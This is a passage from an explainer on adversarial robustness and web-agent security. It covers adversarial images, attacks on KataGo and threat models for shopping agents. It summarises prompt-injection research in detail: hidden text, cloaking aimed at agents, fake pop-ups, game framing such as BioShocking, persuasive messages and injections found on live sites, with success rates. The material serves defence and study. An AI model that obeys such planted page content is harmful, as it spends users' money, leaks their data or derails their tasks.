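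Other replies question what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which non-robust features count as useful only if a model can learn good general representations from them alone.

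### Whether adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution

Most possible grids of pixels look like static. The pictures that could really occur form a thin sheet, called the *manifold*, in the much larger space of all possible grids. According to the off-manifold view, an adversarial change pushes a picture off this sheet into a region where the model has had no training.

Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, created a dataset whose manifold they knew. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, and shifted, stretched, slanted and rotated them. For each adversarial example, the researchers looked for the nearest picture the program could have drawn in the same font. It was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the picture nearly straight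 off the manifold. They found the same pattern on handwritten characters, where they could only approximate the manifold.

They then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by varying only the program's own settings. These were harder to find, but the model did misread some letters that were slightly rotated or slanted and still plainly the same letter. More training data of the usual kind lowered the success rate of these attacks along with the ordinary test error, but hardly changed that of regular attacks, which leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by deliberate search.

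The off-manifold view is compatible with the results of Ilyas and colleagues, because an altered picture can combine the shape of a dog with the fine patterns of a cat. Both occur in real pictures, but never together.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives another reason why an attacker needs to change an image only slightly. The set of images that a model confidently assigns to a class has vastly more dimensions than the set that people would assign to it. The paper uses a simplified model to show how this mismatch makes a classifier fragile, and argues that robustness probably requires eliminating the mismatch.

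### The link to errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples are no closer to ordinary pictures than the models' performance on noisy ones would suggest. Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of a picture, and a linear model gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions wrong. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

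$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\mu$. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy version is much further off, at $\sigma\sqrt n$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 5.54. An error rate of 1% among pictures 5.54 away thus implies an error only 0.23 away, 24 times closer. With three values instead of 3,072, a typical noisy version would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

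Real networks came close to this prediction. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, Ford and colleagues measured how much noise caused a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest mistake an attack could find. For most pictures, the two measurements were related roughly as they would be in a linear model. They also applied a theorem showing that, if the error rate under noise is $\mu$, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has. The theorem covers only noisy pictures, so the evidence linking noise to nearby errors for clean pictures comes from the measurements.

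Ford and colleagues link attacks to error on noisy pictures, which, like regular attacks, are off the manifold. This is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' finding that lower error on clean pictures gave no protection against regular attacks. In Ford and colleagues' tests, training on noisy pictures and training on adversarial examples each improved resistance to both noise and attacks. These gains may not extend to new photographs or redesigned pages, because Taori and colleagues found only weak correlations between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to natural ones.

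### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation starts from how networks store information. A network represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature it tracks as a direction in the space of such lists. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, an arrangement called *superposition*. When the network reads off feature $j$, it also picks up part of every other active feature:

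$$\text{reading of }j=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many. If 50 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1 and the attacker raises the strength of each by 0.2, the reading for feature $j$ rises by 1. Small contributions add up, as in the linear account, but here the overlaps determine which changes work.

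Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in small artificial networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could show only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in real models.

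In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best attack on a simple network from the overlaps between its features, and found that standard attacks closely matched it. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The overlaps also explained whether attacks on one network worked on another. When the training data left networks free to arrange their features differently, 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when patterns in the data forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

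The evidence from more realistic classifiers is mixed. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes well when Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the last layer into two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly with ten (0.16). They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause. In their view, an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

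### Optimised images and text on web pages

An agent that works from screenshots takes in every advertisement and product photo on the page, and third parties supply many of these. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such image could control an agent's next action. They altered only a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot. The target was SeeAct, an agent program whose model first describes the next action and then matches it to an element on the page. The attack had full access to the model's parameters. On 163 tasks covering 137 websites, it made four open models describe the attacker's action in 95% to 98% of cases, and the agent then chose the attacker's element in 70% to 97%.

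The images were also harder to spot than other attacks. Thirty people compared screenshots of this attack with screenshots of five others and said which looked malicious. They picked the other attack in 278 of 300 comparisons. Most of the other attacks put visible text or heavy noise on the page, so the result doesn't show that people would miss the new images when shown them alone. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that changes to plain, light-coloured images can be conspicuous, and that the attack weakens if the agent uses a different screen resolution.

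A real page also changes between visits, so an attack can fail even if it changes the model's answer. An altered image might make the model answer "click 3", but if the shop has reordered its products, number 3 may no longer be the attacker's item. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, therefore counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. They computed each image to work across many arrangements of the page and many wordings of the request. In tests on 13 public websites and a simulated shop, they inserted the altered image only in their own browser, so no real user saw it. They used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item before the image was altered.

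The attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. Its success rate fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points on arrangements it hadn't been computed for. On the public sites, the agent made the wrong click in 90.0% of runs and went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9% of runs.

Two results fit the linear account, in which the effect grows with the size of each change and the number of values changed. On shopping tasks, raising the limit on the change to each colour value from 3% to 6% of its range increased success from 73% to 94%. Success was lowest, at 69% to 80%, on home-service sites, where thumbnails are often smaller. Those tasks also depend more on written details, such as a babysitter's experience, so thumbnail size may not be the only reason.

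Disrupting the computed pattern can weaken the attack, but it can also make the agent less accurate. Compressing every product image as a JPEG left the attack working 75% of the time. Adding strong random noise reduced this to 46%, but the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages fell to 59%.

Attackers can also optimise text in a page's code, although plain-language injections don't need optimisation. They can't change a word by 1%, so they have to search by swapping whole words or characters and keeping the swaps that bring the model closer to the action they want. Text in a comment or a hidden element doesn't need to look normal, because the user never sees it. Dai and colleagues cite AdvAgent, a 2025 method that optimises such text without access to the model's parameters.

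### Attacks on models that the attacker can't inspect

The high success rates for images all come from open models whose parameters the attacker had. Han and colleagues also tried their images on models they hadn't used to compute them, and the attack succeeded 81% to 94% of the time between close relatives, such as successive versions of one model, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time between different families. Relatives often share the component that processes images, so this pattern fits the accounts of both Ilyas and colleagues and Stevinson and colleagues, in which attacks transfer between models that have learned similar features in similar arrangements. An agent built on a lightly modified open model is therefore exposed to attacks from anyone who downloads the original.

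Dai and colleagues optimised images on an open model and tested them on two closed ones. The attack succeeded on 8.4% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 13.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary text in the same part of the page did better on GPT-5.4, at 13.5%, but worse on Gemini, at 5.5%. Attackers who can't inspect a model may therefore gain little by optimising an image instead of writing what they want in text. Even so, the risk adds up for an agent that visits many pages. If each hostile page had an independent 8.4% chance of success, ten of them would hijack the agent at least once 58% of the time.

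## Why one altered page can derail a task of many steps

A web agent's actions determine which pages it reads next. Suppose an agent buying a kettle learned from recordings of a person who always closed the shop's pop-up. If someone moves the close button, the agent may click the advertisement instead and land on a form for an extended warranty. No recording contains that form, so the agent's error rate there may be far higher than the rate its developer measured, and its next click may take it further from the purchase.

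### How errors compound

If each step carried an independent 1% chance of error, an agent would complete 20 steps without error 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$) and make 0.2 errors per task on average. This average applies when an error at one step doesn't change the error rate at later steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much worse things can get without that assumption. In *imitation learning*, a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate on the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, the learner $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

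$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The learner makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never finds its way back, it loses that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\le T^2\varepsilon$$

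With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this gives:

| Steps in the task | Chance of no error | Steps lost if errors are independent | Steps lost if the agent never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 67% | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 37 |

The chance of completing a task without an error is the same whether or not errors compound. Compounding only affects runs that contain an error, such as 18% of 20-step tasks. In those runs, an agent that never recovers loses about 11 steps on average. An attacker can ensure that a run contains an error. If an altered page at step 3 always causes one and the agent never recovers, it loses 18 of the 20 steps, however low its error rate is on ordinary pages.

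The quadratic bound describes the worst case for a given $\varepsilon$, and good training can make $\varepsilon$ very small. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studied learners trained with log loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, longer tasks don't necessarily require more demonstrations for the learner's whole runs to resemble the expert's. Longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from. However, this result assumes the learner acts in the same environment as the expert, and an altered page breaks that assumption.

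Agents built on language models have a further problem, because their earlier responses are part of their input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their input contains their own past errors. Keeping only the most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only if the task doesn't depend on older ones. Prompting the models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. *LEAD* (2026) likewise describes accuracy falling rapidly over long sequences of simple steps.

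### Training on the learner's own mistakes

More recordings of an expert who never gets lost won't teach an agent how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a learner on the expert's runs. The learner then acts, and the expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches. DAgger adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new learner on all of it, and repeats.

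With enough rounds, and if training can fit the collected corrections well, one of the learners satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single model could achieve on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent puts the wrong kettle in the basket, an expert might need two extra steps to fix it, so $u$ would be 2. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the main term is then 0.4, compared with 4 in the quadratic bound. If the agent has already paid for the wrong kettle, the expert may be unable to undo the mistake. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger's bound is no better than the quadratic one.

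Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Extra laps by a human expert didn't improve an ordinary imitator, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Mario game, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the imitator never saw how to get free at close range. Learners trained with DAgger got stuck in the early rounds, received corrections and learned to get free.

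Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in language-model agents that fix software bugs. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, they compared the histories of student models with those of the expert model the students had learned to imitate. The gap dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Some of this gap may be harmless, since there can be several good ways to fix a bug.

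To create corrections, Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each task and had the expert take over at a random turn. They kept only successful runs and trained the student only on the expert's part. After training on 961 corrected runs and 961 expert-only runs, a model with 32 billion parameters fixed 39.0% of the test bugs, compared with 36.0% after training on 3,000 expert-only runs. A larger mixture raised the score to 40.0%, but the score was only 31.8% when the student was also trained on its own steps. The student scored 31.2% before any of this training.

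*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original method. Either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, acted on each turn, and the teacher's share of turns shrank over time. The teacher also supplied an action for every turn the student took. A 4-billion-parameter student fixed 27.3% of the bugs, compared with 22.9% after training on teacher runs alone. The evidence for web agents is thinner, but *LLM4Cov* (2026) reports that Caccia and colleagues (2024) identified training only on expert runs as a central cause of failure.

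DAgger lowers the error rate on states the learner reaches during training. But if nobody alters the pages while the developer collects corrections, the data won't include the correct action for a page that someone alters later.

### Adversarial opponents in simulated games

Someone who can't edit an agent's inputs directly can still influence them by acting in the same environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. The researchers froze the parameters of a runner that had trained against earlier versions of its opponent, then trained a new blocker to beat it. They rewarded the blocker only for winning and gave it no access to the runner's parameters. The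 blocker trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had.

The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without any contact. To confirm that the runner was reacting to these positions, Gleave and colleagues replaced its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. Against a normal blocker, it lost 78% of games instead of 47%, so seeing the opponent was useful in ordinary play.

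Unfamiliarity alone was usually not enough for an opponent to beat a victim. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in the runner game and in sumo wrestling, though they won as many as 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. The adversarial method also had limits. In humanoid sumo, where falling over means losing, the adversary knelt in the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two other victims.

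The victims' internal activations were also unusual. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations during games against a normal opponent, then used it to estimate how probable the activations from other games were. Activations from games against the adversary were the least probable. Random opponents produced activations almost as improbable but seldom won, so unusual activations can't fully explain the adversary's wins.

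Training the runners further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained new blockers against the improved runners, and the new blockers won at least as often as the first had. They won by tripping the runners, because confusing them no longer worked.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Those robots weren't especially skilled, so a better player might have been harder to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go. In this board game, players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in *visits*. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its parameters.

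Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early and won 99.9% of the time when KataGo didn't search ahead. A simple rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely. They then trained a second adversary against the version with the rule, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well above the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

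The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges rings of stones. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. Other programs share the weakness, and exploiting it doesn't require a precise sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked online KataGo bot that the team didn't run.

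KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits after it was trained further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The first was later versions of KataGo, which had more of this training on hand-made positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

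| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
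| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that another ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Any fixed attack was also easy to defend against. In the nine-round defence, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. But it didn't learn to handle ring attacks in general, and new kinds of rings kept beating it even though people found them all about equally easy to counter.

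Attackers may sometimes be able to search directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that does this in games. Developers can use the same kind of search to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

### What carries over to web agents

The adversaries in these games won without tampering with their victims' software. Likewise, sellers and advertisers can influence a web agent through ordinary listings and banners. KataGo's losses show that a system can be very skilled in normal use and still be vulnerable to someone looking for weaknesses, and that a defence against one attack may not stop close variants. Tseng and colleagues considered Go a favourable case for defence because the rules limit an attacker's moves. Web pages allow far more variation, and an attacker can also write instructions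 in plain language.

Other features of games make attacks easier than they would be on the web. A Go adversary makes every second move and can set a trap over a hundred moves or more, while a seller may control only one of the pages an agent visits during a task. Games also have fixed rules and a clear winner, so attackers get reliable feedback from every practice game. Training the ring attack took about 2,200 GPU-days. A web attacker who can run a copy of the agent can practise similarly, but without a copy, the attacker may never learn which attempts worked.

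A web agent can also stop, go back or ask its user, whereas a Go program has to keep playing or resign. In Ross and colleagues' bound, being able to go back keeps $u$ small for actions such as opening the wrong page, though not for sending an email or making a payment. Recovery also depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong. KataGo's estimates gave almost no warning before it lost its stones, and an equally overconfident web agent wouldn't stop to ask. A browser that requires the user to confirm every payment doesn't rely on the agent's judgement at that point.

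## Deciding which changes to a web page to defend against

An agent's developer has to choose which alterations to a page to defend against, because no agent can withstand all of them. An attacker who may rewrite the whole page, for example, can replace every product and price on it. A *threat model* records the developer's choice by specifying what an attacker wants, knows and can change. It therefore determines $A(x)$, the set of altered pages that an attacker could make from page $x$ in the formula for error under attack. If the developer leaves out a kind of change, no test will measure its effect.

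### Writing a threat model

A developer can write one in five steps:

1. Divide the page into regions according to who can write in each.
2. For each writer, describe a goal as an event that a test can detect, such as "the agent puts the sponsored kettle in the basket".
3. Note what the writer knows about the agent and its usual tasks.
4. List what the writer can't touch.
5. Work out the worst result, given what the agent has permission to do.

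Suppose an agent is shopping for a kettle under £30 and opens a marketplace page with product listings, customer reviews and an advertisement slot. The shop's owner controls the whole page and can send different versions to different visitors. A seller writes one product's description and supplies its photographs, and a reviewer writes a few sentences. What an advertiser can change depends on how the shop built the page. If the advertisement sits in a frame loaded from another site, the browser stops its code from altering anything outside the frame. If the shop runs the advertiser's script as part of its own page, the script can also rewrite the reviews and prices. Whoever runs the network, such as a café with public Wi-Fi, can block or delay a page sent over a properly encrypted connection but can't alter it.

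Who can write to each part of a web page matters when deciding which changes to defend against. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 web archive for text meant to instruct an AI. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, which are roughly websites. Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections, contributors such as employers posting job advertisements placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8%. But one operator's setting can repeat an injection across thousands of pages, and commenters' injections appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts.

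The reviewer never sees the user's request but can guess that someone reading about kettles wants to buy one. Anyone can also install a popular agent and test draft reviews on it. A cautious defender therefore assumes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure.

A developer can base a defence on whatever the person altering the page can't change. Someone posting a product review can't change the listed price, the site's address, the user's request or the browser's payment confirmation. The shop's owner can change the price, so a defence against the owner has to rely on the request and the confirmation. How much the user can lose depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only fill a basket, a mistake wastes the user's time, but if it has a stored card, a mistake can spend the user's money.

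| Who | What they can change | Changes to expect | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | The whole page, and who receives which version | A separate page for agents; a "Continue" button that now places the order | An unwanted purchase or a higher price |
| Seller | One product's text and photographs | Slanted praise; hidden instructions; an image optimised to steer the model | A worse or dearer kettle |
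| Reviewer | The text of one review | Instructions addressed to shopping assistants; a link to another site | The wrong kettle, or a visit to a hostile site |
| Advertiser | The advertisement slot, or the whole page if its script runs there | A fake dialog or button | A visit to a hostile site |
| Network operator | Unencrypted pages; the delivery of encrypted ones | Missing or half-loaded content | A failed task, or any of the harms above if the page is unencrypted |
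| Nobody hostile | Whatever a redesign touches | A moved search box; a new pop-up | A failed task or a wrong click |

### How each kind of change works

A detector for unfamiliar inputs can miss a hostile page that looks familiar. The threat model should therefore record whether each change makes the page unfamiliar to the machine-learning model, exploits a pattern that model learned from ordinary pages, or does both.

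*Content that people don't see* can sit in many places besides the comments, image descriptions and transparent elements already described. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites an attack that uses a doctored font. The font draws the wrong shapes for the underlying characters, so a person sees a different sentence from the one the agent reads. The survey also cites a test on 280 pages in which instructions hidden in the HTML altered 15% to 29% of summaries, depending on the model.

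Injections from live sites were much less effective. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages containing real injections and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of cases when they read plain text, and in 1.1% when they read HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows a sentence was hidden, so the sentence looks like part of the article. However, 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

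Hidden text mainly exploits a familiar pattern, since ordinary pages contain plenty of hidden text and models learn in training to follow instructions. Some attackers also disguise the words, which makes the input unfamiliar as well. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found live pages that did this with look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters and several layers of encoding.

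*Cloaking* aimed at agents depends on the server recognising them. Franklin and colleagues describe a scheme by Zychlinski (2025) in which a script checks the visitor's browser settings, network address, behaviour and traces of automation software. If the visitor seems to be an agent, the server sends a page that looks the same but contains instructions to leak data or misuse the agent's tools. This is particularly dangerous because a person who opens the page to check it will find nothing wrong. Whether the input is unfamiliar to the model depends on what the server sends.

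Chen and colleagues' survey of cloaking wouldn't have reliably caught this scheme. The survey compared the pages that two clients received, and a server that judged visitors by their behaviour instead of their declared name could have sent both clients the same altered page.

*Deceptive pop-ups and notices* imitate things a visitor must deal with before continuing, such as cookie banners or system messages. They exploit the fact that clicking "Accept" is usually the way to continue on ordinary sites. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on simulated Android phones in which fake notifications succeeded in up to 93% of cases. In another test, pop-ups that people would easily have ignored diverted agents that worked from screenshots.

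*Slanted wording* contains no instructions, so a filter for commands won't catch it. A seller might, for example, call a kettle "the industry-standard solution". Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that models rate the same story differently depending on who they are told wrote it, and that shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. Slanted wording works entirely through familiar patterns. It is also hard to prohibit, since honest advertising uses the same phrases. A workable threat model would define the harm by its result, such as the agent picking a kettle that does worse on the user's own criteria.

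*Fictional or game framing* persuades the agent that its actions have no real consequences. LayerX, a browser-security company, demonstrated this with an attack it named BioShocking, in which a web page presents a game that the agent can win only by breaking its safety rules. The attack worked on six products, including ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, according to *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* (Harper, 2026). The user has to ask the agent to play. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI fixed the problem, that Anthropic's fix failed and that the other four companies ignored the report or never responded. This framing probably both puts the agent in an unusual situation, since web pages rarely invite browsing agents to play games, and exploits language models' learned ability to play along with a story.

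*Changed control behaviour* leaves the page's appearance unchanged, as when the checkout's "Continue" button began to place the order without showing a summary. This kind of concept shift exploits a familiar pattern, and the agent can't detect it by reading the page more carefully. If the first click is irreversible, protection has to come from outside the page, such as from a payment confirmation in the browser.

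### The six classes of AI Agent Traps

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by which part of the agent's work they affect. *Content injection* affects perception and includes hidden text and cloaking. *Semantic manipulation* affects reasoning, through slanted wording or harmful requests presented as security exercises. *Cognitive state* traps corrupt the agent's memory or the documents it retrieves, and *behavioural control* traps give it explicit commands, such as one to send private files to an attacker. *Systemic* traps target many agents at once, for instance with a fabricated financial report that makes them all sell. *Human-in-the-loop* traps use the agent against the person supervising it, perhaps with a technical summary that a tired reviewer will approve.

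This list helps a developer notice omissions. For example, an agent that keeps notes about a shop could carry a sentence planted in a review into next week's task. But the list is incomplete as a threat model because its classes don't specify who can write to which parts of a page. The classes also overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. One review could contain hidden text, praise for a kettle and an instruction to make a purchase, which would put it in three classes. The list also doesn't include a button that stops doing what it used to do.

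Some classes of trap have stronger evidence behind them than others. Franklin and colleagues describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, and expect them to emerge as agents become common. Part of their case for systemic traps is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which involved trading programs but no language models. Yet according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Matija Franklin wrote on X that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper's caveats are a better guide than his post. A developer of a shopping agent can reasonably start with injection, manipulation and explicit commands, add memory if the agent has one, and leave market-wide cascades until later.

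Franklin and colleagues also want the law to distinguish active traps, which a site builds to hijack agents, from what they call passive adversarial examples, which are content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations. The term "adversarial example" usually implies that somebody changed the input on purpose. The distinction matters for liability, because the law hasn't settled whether the agent's operator, the model's provider or the site's owner is responsible if a hijacked agent commits a financial crime.

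The distinction is less useful for engineering because it depends on the site owner's intentions, which the agent can't observe. A checkout without an order summary costs the user the same money whether the shop removed it through carelessness or as a trick. Some cases also fall in between. Google scanned a public web archive for injections and published the results in April 2026. It found that some authors had added instructions asking AI tools to include relevant context in their summaries, for the benefit of readers.

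### How often persuasive text diverts an agent

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, measured how well an attacker can do by editing a single piece of text on a site. They used copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork, with three everyday tasks on each. On each site they replaced some text that an outsider could plausibly write, such as the location of a calendar event, with a persuasive message of about 790 characters and a button or link. Every message combined one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five methods known to manipulate language models, which made 630 trials for each model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked and landed on the attacker's site.

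| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average was 25%. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is resistant. Llama 4 Maverick failed most tasks even without an attack, so its rate may be low because it was bad at completing tasks in general, including the click the attacker wanted. All six models date from 2025, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

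Small changes to the attack often at least doubled its success rate. On one email task, three models clicked a button in 46%, 66% and 46% of trials, but clicked a link with the same message in only 6%, 9% and 6%. Changing up to a fifth of the message's words to mention the user's task raised the average rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. These comparisons use small samples. For example, GPT-5's rate on the calendar task doubled because it clicked twice in 35 trials instead of once.

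Where a message appeared mattered even more. On the LinkedIn copy, the user asked which countries a candidate could work in, and three open models followed 52% of the messages in the candidate's "About" section, compared with 4% of those in a random post. The agent had good reason to read the "About" section closely because the answer would normally be there. Similarly, if users often ask for "a well-reviewed kettle", reviews deserve more attention in the threat model.

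An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can practise on the most resistant one available. On average, 82.5% of the messages that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models, while only 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on GPT-5. Han and colleagues' optimised images transferred far less well between model families.

Korgul and colleagues count a click as a successful attack because the attacker controls everything the agent reads next, which gives someone who can only post a review the powers of a site owner. But the agent may still refuse to hand over a password after clicking, so a click does not always lead to theft. Franklin and colleagues cite another benchmark, WASP, in which injections partly took control of agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal much less often.

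### What security teams have found on live sites

Researchers found many attempts on live sites in 2026, but the main reports don't document any user losing money or data through an agent.

Khodayari and colleagues used two more search services to extend their collection to 15,387 injections, then sorted them by purpose, sometimes giving one injection several labels. Most (8,894) were meant to disrupt the AI, typically by telling it to output random numbers or other nonsense. 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to expose bots, and 1,521 to promote a product, source or person. Only 13 were meant to steal data. Google also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI away, with little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers had published. Defensive text can still harm an innocent user, whose shopping agent may abandon its task when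 it reads the text.

Such pages are also rare. The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues found amount to about one in 124,000, so an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet roughly three a year. This is a minimum, since the search relied on known English phrases and couldn't detect cloaking or see behind most logins. The number may be rising. Google's count of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google published no absolute figure. Forcepoint, a security company, published its own evidence of live attacks in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

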